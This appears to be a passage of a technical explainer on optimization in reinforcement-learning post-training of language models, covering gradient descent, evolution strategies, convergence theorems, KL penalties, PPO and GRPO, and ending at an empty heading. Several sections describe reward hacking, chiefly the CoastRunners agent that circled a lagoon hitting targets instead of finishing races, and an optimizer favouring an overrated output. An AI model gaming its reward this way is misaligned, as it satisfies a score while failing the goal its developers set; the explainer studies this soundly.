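# Gradient descent, hill-climbing and proxy objectives in reinforcement learning post-training

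## What are gradient descent, hill-climbing and reinforcement learning post-training?

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, which produces a system that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns that system into one that answers questions, follows instructions and carries out tasks. A growing share of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm updates the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

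The intended objective is what the developers want the system to achieve. They can seldom write it down in full, so they optimize a proxy objective instead, which is a score that a computer can calculate for every output. They can do this with several quite different procedures, some of which use the slope of the score and others only its value.

### Gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Training needs a loss, a formula that turns the network's performance on some data into one number, where lower is better. In pretraining, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

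The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent updates each parameter by subtracting its slope multiplied by a number called the learning rate.

Two parameters are enough to see it work. Let the loss be

L(a, b) = (a − 3)² + 2(b + 1)²

which has its minimum, zero, at a = 3 and b = −1. Start at a = 0, b = 0, where the loss is 9 + 2 = 11. The slope in a is 2(a − 3) = −6, and the slope in b is 4(b + 1) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

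a = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6  
b = 0 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.4

and the loss falls to 5.76 + 0.72 = 6.48. Both parameters have moved toward their best values. The next step computes new slopes at the new point and repeats the procedure.

A learning rate that is too high can increase the loss. With a rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the same step lands at a = 6, b = −4, on the far side of the minimum, and the loss rises to 27. Practitioners use far smaller rates on real models, and reduce them further after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, reports that the open model OLMo 2 used a peak rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in the first stage of post-training, where the datasets are smaller and the model already works well.

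Training software rarely computes the exact gradient, because that would take a pass over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch instead. When the aim is to raise a score rather than lower a loss, the method adds the gradient instead of subtracting it and is called gradient ascent.

### Search with scores alone

Hill-climbing proposes a change, scores the result and keeps the change if the score has improved, without using slopes. For the same function and starting point, where the loss is 11, a random proposal might lower a by 0.5 and b by 0.2. The loss there is 13.53, so the algorithm discards the proposal. If a second proposal raises both parameters by 0.5 from the starting point, the loss falls to 6.25 + 4.5 = 10.75, and the algorithm moves to the new point.

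That second move took b in the wrong direction, away from −1. Hill-climbing accepted it because the gain from changing a was larger than the harm from changing b, and a single score for the whole change cannot separate the two effects. The gradient contained a separate number for each parameter. This difference matters little with two parameters, but when there are billions, one score per trial gives very little information about which parameters to move and in which direction. But hill-climbing works on functions that have no usable slope, such as the number of tests a program passes.

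Random search, a cruder method, draws many candidates independently, scores them all and keeps the best, so no trial guides the next. Evolution strategies (ES) make better use of the scores. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) applies ES to all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round adds random noise to the parameters of multiple copies of the model (30 in the paper), scores each copy's answers, and shifts the model's parameters toward those of the copies that scored well. ES estimates the direction of this shift from the scores, so it doesn't need backpropagation, the backward pass through a network that computes its gradient.

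Best-of-N searches among a model's outputs without changing its parameters. The model produces N answers to a prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of four and the scorer always recognizes a correct solution, the best of eight independent attempts is correct about 90 per cent of the time, since all eight fail with probability 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10. Developers can also use a reward model to filter candidate answers and then train the model on those that pass, which Lambert describes as rejection sampling.

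### The stages of post-training

Lambert illustrates the starting point for post-training with a prompt to the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B: "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the correct name, but they differed in how they responded to the prompt.

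Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but compute it only on the response tokens. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some skills. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe became a template for later projects, used about 10,000 examples by Lambert's account, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

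SFT requires a person or another model to supply good responses. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to judge the model's own responses, and it can push the model away from bad responses as well as toward good ones. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) distinguishes the forms of post-training by what judges the responses. The judge is a trained model in preference tuning and a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

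A trained judge of this kind is a reward model, and the method that uses it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a network to give each response a score r, such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, people should prefer each half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, they should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, then used to score responses that no one had compared.

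When a program can check the answer, a reward model may only add error. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for choosing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Every prompt in the training set allowed an unambiguous check, so the team did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". For open-ended writing, which allows no such check, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses a publicly available reward model and penalizes over-long responses. Rubrics are an intermediate option. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as breaking quality into explicit criteria, each judged by a language model, and combining the judgments into a score with a formula. Rubrics extend RL to tasks without a single right answer, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

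Once responses can be scored, training can update the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The software draws a batch of prompts, samples one or more responses to each from the current policy, scores them, and changes the parameters so that higher-scoring responses become more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. Then it samples again from the changed policy.

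Unlike the toy function, a checker that returns "pass" or "fail" has no slope with respect to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient algorithms instead use the slope of the probability that the model gives to each response, and multiply these slopes by numbers derived from the scores. This lets post-training use gradient methods even when the only scores are pass or fail. The two most common policy-gradient algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

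The order of the stages varies between developers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains a separate expert for each domain, with SFT and then GRPO, before training a single model to match the experts' output probabilities on text the single model writes itself. The *K2-Horizon* team trained five RL experts for its largest model directly after pretraining, a late phase of which had already included instructions and records of tool use. The team then merged the experts' parameters into one model and ran SFT last to repair the remaining gaps. RL also takes more computing power than it used to. Lambert puts the RL training of DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR popular, at 147,000 GPU-hours against 2.8 million for pretraining, or about 5 per cent, and expects the share to keep growing.

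### KL divergence

Every update moves the policy away from its starting point, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a policy that answers a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. After tuning, it answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time. For each answer, divide the new probability by the old one, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the new probability. The KL divergence is the sum:

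0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

Divergence is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. If the probability of "yes" rises from 50 per cent to 100, the divergence is 0.69 nats. It is much larger when a rare answer becomes common, reaching 4.5 nats if "yes" goes from 1 per cent to 99. A real model has far more than two possible responses, so training software estimates the divergence from samples.

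KL divergence is a measure of distance moved and carries no information about whether the move was a good one. A policy that shifted to 90 per cent "no" would also be 0.37 nats from the start. (It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51.)

RLHF commonly subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to the KL divergence times a constant β that the developers choose. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0, and β is 1. The original policy answers "yes" half the time, so its average reward is 0.5, with no penalty. At 90 per cent "yes" the total is 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, slightly better than the original. At 100 per cent it is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is worse than the original. The best total is near 73 per cent. With β at 0.1, the penalty is so weak that the best policy almost always answers "yes". The penalty limits how far training can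 shift the policy to increase the reward, whether or not the reward measures what the developers want.

### From intention to training step

Suppose a team wants a model that solves mathematics problems by sound reasoning. That is the intention. The team has no program that recognizes sound reasoning, so it compares the model's final answer with a known solution, and a lucky guess earns as much as a proof. The comparison supplies the proxy score. Since it has no slope, the training code computes the gradient of something else again, a formula that combines the scores with the model's probabilities and stands in for the average proxy score. This formula is the surrogate objective. And the code cannot evaluate the formula over every possible problem and response, so it works from a finite sample, a batch of problems with a few responses to each. The full chain of substitutions runs:

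intention → proxy score → surrogate objective → finite sample

An error can enter at any of the arrows, and the absence of error at one is not evidence that the others are free of it. For example, using more samples brings the estimate closer to the surrogate objective but does nothing about lucky guesses.

The best-known failure at the first arrow comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent trained to play it. Players understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that points would be a good enough measure of racing. The trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored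 on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

The optimization worked correctly and found a higher score than people did. People who play the game are mostly trying to win the race, so those who score high presumably also finish it. Nothing in the training tied a high score to finishing, so the researchers' assumption that the two went together failed when the agent played differently from the people whose play had made it plausible.

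This case is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The saying grew out of the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remarks on monetary policy. It is too blunt to use as a forecast because it leaves out how far a measure can be optimized before it fails. OpenAI observed in the same account of the boat that training on an imperfect proxy often works well.

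## What does a convergence guarantee cover?

A convergence guarantee is a theorem about where an optimizer ends up, or how fast it gets there, under stated assumptions about the function being optimized. The basic theorem for gradient descent assumes only that the loss has a lower bound and that its slope does not change too abruptly. The loss can be non-convex, with any number of valleys, ridges and plateaus. A neural network's loss is non-convex.

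### Gradient descent on a smooth loss

Here f is the loss, ∇f(x) is its gradient at the parameter setting x, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The loss is smooth with constant L if moving a distance d changes the gradient by at most L × d. The last section's toy function, (a − 3)² + 2(b + 1)², has L = 4, because the slope in b changes by 4 for each unit of b.

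Smoothness limits how far the loss can stray from a straight-line forecast. This is the descent lemma, and *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (2026) contains a short proof of it:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

The first two terms on the right are the value at y predicted from the gradient at x, and the last term is the largest possible error in that prediction. Between x and y, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most an amount that grows steadily from zero to L‖y − x‖, so the average difference is at most half of L‖y − x‖.

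Now let y be the result of one gradient step with learning rate 1/L, so that y − x = −∇f(x)/L. The forecast term becomes −‖∇f(x)‖²/L and the error term +‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which leaves

f(y) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L)

Each step lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient length divided by 2L. But the loss starts at f₀ and cannot fall below its lower limit f*, so the drops over T steps add up to no more than f₀ − f*. If every gradient along the way were long, the drops would exceed that budget. Hence

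smallest ‖∇f‖² in T steps ≤ 2L(f₀ − f*)/T

With L = 10, f₀ − f* = 5 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so at some point in the run the gradient had a length of at most 0.1. Guaranteeing a length of at most 0.01, ten times shorter, takes 100 times as many steps, or one million.

The lemma also explains why one learning rate in the last section was too high. *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) shows that the loss never rises if the learning rate is below 2/L. For the toy function that limit is 0.5, which allows the rate of 0.1 but not the rate of 1.

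The theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, but the loss there may still be high. Take f(x, y) = x² + cos y, which satisfies both assumptions. Gradient descent from x = 2, y = 0 moves straight along the x direction to the origin, where both slopes are zero and the loss is 1. The minimum is −1, at x = 0, y = π. The origin is a saddle, a low point in one direction and a high point in another, and here a tiny nudge to y would be enough to escape it. A tiny nudge doesn't help at a local minimum, a valley floor with a deeper valley elsewhere. Either kind of point satisfies the guarantee. So does a point on a long, gentle slope. Where the gradient has length 0.1, the loss could keep falling at that rate for 50 units of distance and drop by the full 5.

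Real networks can also violate the smoothness assumption. The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the target output for an input of 1 is 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)², and its slope in a changes at the rate 2b². This rate grows without limit as b grows, so no single L bounds it everywhere. The theorem still applies to a run that stays within a bounded region, using an L that holds there, but practitioners choose learning rates by trial rather than from a known L.

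### Noisy gradients

Batch estimates of the gradient are noisy, and noise slows the guarantee considerably. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, assumed estimates that are correct on average and have a mean squared error of at most σ². Their method runs gradient descent with such estimates and returns one of the points it visited, picked at random. With the best constant learning rate, their bound on the average squared gradient length at that point comes to

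2L(f₀ − f*)/T + 2σ√(2L(f₀ − f*)/T)

With the same numbers as before and σ = 1, ten thousand noisy steps give 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, compared with 0.01 for exact gradients. The noisy method needs about four million steps to reach 0.01. Halving the gradient length takes four times as many steps with exact gradients, and sixteen times as many with noisy ones once the noise term dominates.

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that, under the same assumptions on the noise, every method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient estimates in the worst case to find a point with gradient length ε. Stochastic gradient descent already achieves that rate, so no other algorithm can improve on it in general.

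The condition that gradient estimates be correct on average may not hold in post-training. PPO and GRPO clip and normalize the quantities they use to compute the gradient, so the result may not match the gradient of the expected proxy score, no matter how large the batch is.

### Search without gradients

Methods that use only the values of a function have guarantees of the same form, but the bounds get worse as the number of parameters n grows. The standard analysis is in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011), which Nesterov later revised and published with Vladimir Spokoiny. The method draws a random direction u, with an independent normally distributed number for each parameter. It measures how much the loss changes after a small step μ along u, divides by μ to estimate the slope in that direction, and moves downhill along u in proportion to the slope.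 This is closer to evolution strategies with a single noisy copy than to plain hill-climbing.

Averaged over all directions, the move points along the true gradient (exactly so as μ shrinks to zero). A single move is mostly sideways, though, because a random direction among n dimensions has little to do with the one that matters. Nesterov showed that the squared length of the estimate is on average up to n + 4 times that of the gradient. Putting this into the descent lemma shows the consequence. The useful first term stays the same, the error term grows by a factor of n + 4, and the learning rate has to shrink by that factor to compensate. The bound becomes

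average ‖∇f‖² over T steps ≤ 2L(n + 4)(f₀ − f*)/T

Nesterov's summary is that such methods usually need at most n times as many iterations as gradient descent, where n is the number of parameters. This at most doubles the iterations for two parameters, but with 8 billion parameters, the example that took gradient descent 10,000 steps could take up to 80 trillion.

Yet Qiu and colleagues tuned models of that size with 30 noisy copies per round. The bound describes the worst case, in which the loss curves as sharply as L allows in every direction. If the loss curves in only k directions and is nearly straight in the rest, sideways movement along the straight ones does no harm, and the factor falls from about n to about k. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces n with a smaller "effective dimension" for functions that have one. This helps explain why ES works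 on large models, though the theorem doesn't give the value of k for any particular model.

With a noise size μ above zero, gradient-free search follows the slope of a smoothed function instead of f itself. The smoothed function's value at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. Nesterov showed that the two functions differ by at most μ²Ln/2 when f is smooth. A count of passed tests changes in jumps, so this bound does not apply to it. ES can still improve the average count over noisy copies of the model, but the bound does not limit how far that average can be from the count for the unperturbed model, which is the one developers will use.

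### Global results for policy gradients

The theorems so far guarantee convergence only to a point where the gradient is zero. For policy gradients, there are proofs of a much stronger result, convergence to the best possible policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such proof for the commonly used softmax policies, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) added a rate of convergence.

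Their setting is a Markov decision process: an agent in one of finitely many states chooses an action, collects a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to another state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The results concern tabular policies, which have a separate parameter θ for every pair of state and action. The softmax formula turns parameters into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to e^θ. In the simplest case there is one state and a single choice among K outputs, and the slope of the average reward in an output's parameter is

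(probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward)

Training raises the probability of outputs that earn above-average reward and lowers the probability of the others. But if the policy almost never produces an excellent output, the slope toward that output is near zero, so the policy takes a long time to find it.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy. For the single-state case, Mei and colleagues proved that after t steps the average reward is at most 1/(c²t) below the best, where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best output during the run. If the policy starts uniform over K outputs, the bound is 5K²/t. With 10,000 outputs, this guarantees an average reward within 0.01 of the best only after 50 billion steps.

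Mei and colleagues demonstrated the dependence on c with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run, the policy began with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and was close to optimal after 100 steps. In another, they swapped the first two probabilities. This made the second-best action five times as likely as the best, so its parameter rose over four times as fast. The policy came to choose the second-best action almost every time, and the average reward approached 0.9. The gradient for the best action's parameter was then a slight advantage multiplied by a tiny probability, so the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action.

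With many states the delay can be far worse. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed processes in which the number of steps is a power of the number of states, and the exponent itself grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards count. This happens even with exact gradients and a benign start. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to converge to a global optimum, but can take impractically long to do so. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) presents both results and attributes the slowness to the same cause, which is that the probability of the best action has fallen close to zero.

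Other methods converge much faster. Natural policy gradient rescales each step to account for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, in the single-state case, it comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/ε steps, or 200 steps for an ε of 0.01, regardless of the number of outputs. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall shrinks exponentially with an added entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. This speed comes from changing the function being maximized, so the policy converges to the optimum of reward plus bonus, which still gives inferior outputs some probability.

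How much of this survives in a language model? Four of the assumptions fail.

- **A parameter for every choice.** With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, and a tabular policy needs separate parameters for each. A language model shares a few billion parameters among all texts, so an update that makes one response likelier also shifts others. The best policy may not be among those it can represent, in which case, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the most one can hope for is the best policy in the restricted class.
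- **Exact gradients.** The exact gradient contains a contribution from every possible response, however improbable. A batch contains only the responses that the model happened to produce. If a good response never turns up, its reward cannot enter the estimate.
- **Starting points that cover every state.** The proofs let training begin in any state with some positive probability. Post-training begins from a fixed set of prompts. Mei and colleagues showed what can go wrong with a process in which each state leads only to itself. A state that training leaves out has a gradient of zero, and the policy there stays as bad as it was.
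- **Plain gradient ascent on the average reward.** Post-training uses PPO, GRPO and their relatives, which ascend a modified function.

Agarwal and colleagues also showed that a policy can have a tiny gradient and still be far from the best when coverage fails. Their example is a chain of states with four actions in each, where only the far end carries a reward. If the policy chooses the action that leads onward less than a quarter of the time in every state, then for a chain of 1,002 states their bound puts the length of the gradient below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy falls short of the best by at least 125 units of reward. This policy meets the standard of gradient descent's basic theorem, a small gradient, from the first step. A language model that must write a long proof and gets no reward until the last line is right faces a similar problem if it starts out very unlikely to succeed. Pretraining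 and supervised fine-tuning matter so much to RL partly because they make good responses likely enough to learn from before RL begins.

### The function supplied

Even if all the assumptions held and a developer had a proof that training would find the global optimum in reasonable time, that would be the optimum of the function in the training code. Each proof above starts from a loss f or a reward r and uses only its mathematical properties, such as smoothness or a range from 0 to 1. A reward that measures the wrong thing can also have these properties.

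For example, a policy might choose among 10,000 outputs that are all equally likely at the start. An output's true value is the score the developers would give it if they had unlimited time. These values lie between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The proxy gives every output its true value except one, which has a true value of 0 but gets a proxy score of 100.

A perfect optimizer picks the output with the highest proxy score, which here is the worthless one. The proxy's average error is only 100/10,000 = 0.01, and a team that checked 1,000 of the outputs, drawn at random without repeats, would have a 90% chance of missing the bad one and finding no error.

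The theorem of Mei and colleagues applies here once the scores are divided by 100 to fit the range from 0 to 1. It guarantees an average rescaled score of at least 0.99 within 50 billion steps of gradient ascent. Every output except the worthless one has a rescaled score of at most 0.01, so the policy must by then produce the worthless output about 99 per cent of the time, and the average true value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01 or less. Natural policy gradient, a better optimizer with a stronger theorem, is guaranteed to do the same within 200 steps.

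A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to high regret, the gap between the best achievable true value and the true value of what the optimizer chose. The average weights each error by how often the starting policy produces the output, but a maximizer picks the output with the highest score, even if the starting policy rarely produces it. For an output with starting probability p, an average error of ε allows an overestimate of up to ε/p. If the output appears once in a million samples, an average error of 0.01 is compatible with an overestimate of 10,000.

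The direction of the error also matters. If the proxy had instead underrated one output by 100, the maximizer would have passed it over and taken the next best, which, with 10,000 outputs to choose from, would have been almost as good. Maximization favors overrated outputs, so overestimates and underestimates that cancel in an average do not cancel when the maximizer picks a single output.

### Is misspecification inevitable?

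Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, turn this gap into a general argument for limiting optimization. They begin with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the common belief that a trained model in fact achieves the best possible value of its objective. To show that it fails, they split the shortfall into three parts, all measured on the loss the model would have over the full range of real situations:

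- **approximation error:** the best model that the architecture can represent is worse than the best conceivable function;
- **estimation error:** the model that fits the training data best is worse than the best representable model, because the data are finite and may be skewed;
- **optimization error:** training stops at a model other than the one that fits the data best.

Of the three parts in this split, the convergence theorems concern only optimization error. Running a better optimizer for longer does not change the other two.

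The optimization part of the decomposition can be negative, although Maier and colleagues describe all three parts as zero or greater, so that any one of them above zero is enough to refute the assumption. Suppose the best conceivable function has a loss of 0.10, the best representable model 0.12, the model that fits the training data best 0.20, and the model training actually returns 0.15, because the team stopped early. The approximation error is 0.02 and the estimation error 0.08, but the optimization error is −0.05, since stopping early reduced the loss. The general conclusion still holds, because the total is above zero and real models do fall short of the ideal. But incomplete optimization does not always add to the loss, and the paper's own remedy of early stopping depends on it sometimes helping.

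Maier and colleagues also argue that even a model that satisfied its objective perfectly would miss the developers' goal, because misspecification is inevitable. Human preferences are vague and depend on context, people disagree about what truthfulness or ethical conduct require, and in experiments even a single person's choices violate the axioms of a consistent utility function. A reward model learned from such preferences has the same problem and adds errors of its own.

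This claim is too strong if it is meant to cover every objective. If the goal is a valid proof of a given theorem in a formal language, a correct proof checker captures it exactly. Sorting a list and factoring a number can also be checked exactly. The claim is more convincing for the general-purpose systems that the paper is mainly about. Even in the narrow cases, a checker doesn't capture the whole goal if developers also want a proof that people can read, or care how the model found it.

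The reasons also conflict somewhat. The paper's later mathematics treats the goal as a function that gives each model a number. If people have no coherent utility function, that function doesn't exist, and the proxy has no true goal to deviate from. Vague preferences are a serious problem, but a different one from a measurable gap between the proxy and the goal.

More important for the paper's conclusion, a proxy can differ from the goal without being harmful to maximize. A proxy equal to twice the true value is misspecified everywhere but has the same best output. If a proxy is off by at most 0.01 on every output, maximizing it loses at most 0.02 of true value. In the 10,000-output example, a single large overestimate caused the damage. Whether a proxy has such errors, and whether the optimizer can reach them, depends on the case. Maier and colleagues concede this when they describe a benign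 regime, in which optimization stays useful because extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy.

They then argue that general-purpose systems probably fall outside it, because their errors can grow along the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a plausibility argument, and the theorems behind it cover particular families of probability distributions. Not knowing which regime applies is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the bad one does. Even if nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, as they assume, people might still find it during training by judging fresh outputs.

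## What function does post-training optimize?

Reinforcement learning sets out to maximize the average proxy score of the policy's responses. The formulas in common use depart from that average, some by design and some by accident. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and let R(y) be the proxy score of that response. The average score is

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

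where the sum runs over every possible response. The full objective averages J over the training prompts. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is simply the success rate, p.

### The score-function gradient

A change in the parameters changes π(y) but not R(y), because a given text earns the same score whatever the policy. The gradient is therefore

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. Sampling responses doesn't help yet, because the terms are not weighted by the probabilities of the responses. But the slope of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so π(y) ∇log π(y) can take the place of ∇π(y):

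∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

This is an average over responses drawn from the policy, which software can estimate. It samples a response, scores it, computes the slope of the response's log-probability by backpropagation and multiplies the two. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. (Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, a term that has nothing to do with the proxy score.)

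The software samples the reward but never differentiates it, so a pass-or-fail check is enough. Even a reward model, which is a differentiable neural network, provides only one number per response.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The update is therefore a supervised fine-tuning step on the model's own output, weighted by the score, as Davis and Recht point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025).

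Raw scores give a noisy estimate of the gradient. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ and answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), currently 0.25. The slope of the log-probability is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. With scores of 1 and 0, a correct sample gives an update of 0.75 and a wrong one gives 0, for an average of 0.1875, the true slope of p. If a baseline of 0.25, the average score, is subtracted from both scores, a correct sample gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one gives −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625. The average update is still 0.1875, but its variance falls by more than half. A baseline never shifts the average, because probabilities add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π zero. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

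### The KL-regularized objective

In RLHF, developers usually maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

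β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. In the first section's yes-or-no example, with β = 1, the formula gives "yes" a probability of e/(e + 1), which is the 73 per cent stated there.

The optimal policy is the starting policy with every response reweighted by an exponential of its score, so small differences in score can have large effects. At β = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against another by about 22,000. If the starting policy produces a response once in a million samples, and a faulty reward model scores it two points above all the others, the optimal policy produces it 99.8 per cent of the time. The protection the penalty offers therefore depends on β and on the size of the proxy's errors.

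When responses are scored only as right or wrong, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so a lucky guess and a sound proof that both reach the correct answer are as likely relative to each other as they were before training.

Developers who train reasoning models with a rule-based checker often drop the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives the usual reasons. A reward model is reliable only near the text it was trained on, and a rule-based checker doesn't have that weakness. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the starting policy. However, checkers can have loopholes too, and without the penalty nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point.

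### PPO's clipped surrogate

Generating responses is expensive, so training software often makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token: its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. With ρ for the ratio and A for the advantage, PPO maximizes the sum over tokens of

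min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the value stops rising once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and the token then contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −1, the value stops rising once the ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If a token with an advantage of +1 has become half as likely, the formula uses 0.5 instead of the clipped 0.8, so the token still contributes a gradient and later updates can raise its probability again.

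At the first update every ratio is 1, and the formula's gradient equals the REINFORCE gradient with a baseline. The match weakens with later updates because the formula still averages over texts from the old policy, without accounting for how often the new policy would write them. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical configuration of 128 problems, 16 responses to each and four updates per batch. The paper also studies a further distortion of the objective, which arises when the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

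PPO normally takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the score from a partial response. Training this second network takes considerable extra compute.

### GRPO's group of answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without the value model. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

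advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO assigns this advantage to every token in an answer. It uses the advantage in PPO's clipped objective and averages the result over the tokens of each answer, then over the group. The original version also includes a KL penalty.

Suppose the policy gives eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the advantage is 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The values for other groups of eight are as follows.

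| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

These figures use a standard deviation calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by G, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Software that divides by G − 1 gives slightly smaller advantages.

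When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the group gives no signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts produces such a group 92 per cent of the time. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows how common this is before training. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each mathematics problem 16 times. It failed every time on 21.4 per cent of the problems and succeeded every time on 32.4 per cent, so the developers kept only the remaining 46.2 per cent to train it.

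The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so at the start of each batch, when every ratio is 1, the surrogate objective is zero whether the policy solves a tenth of its problems or nine-tenths. Its value therefore doesn't measure how good the policy is, though its slope is useful for training.

### The arcsine objective

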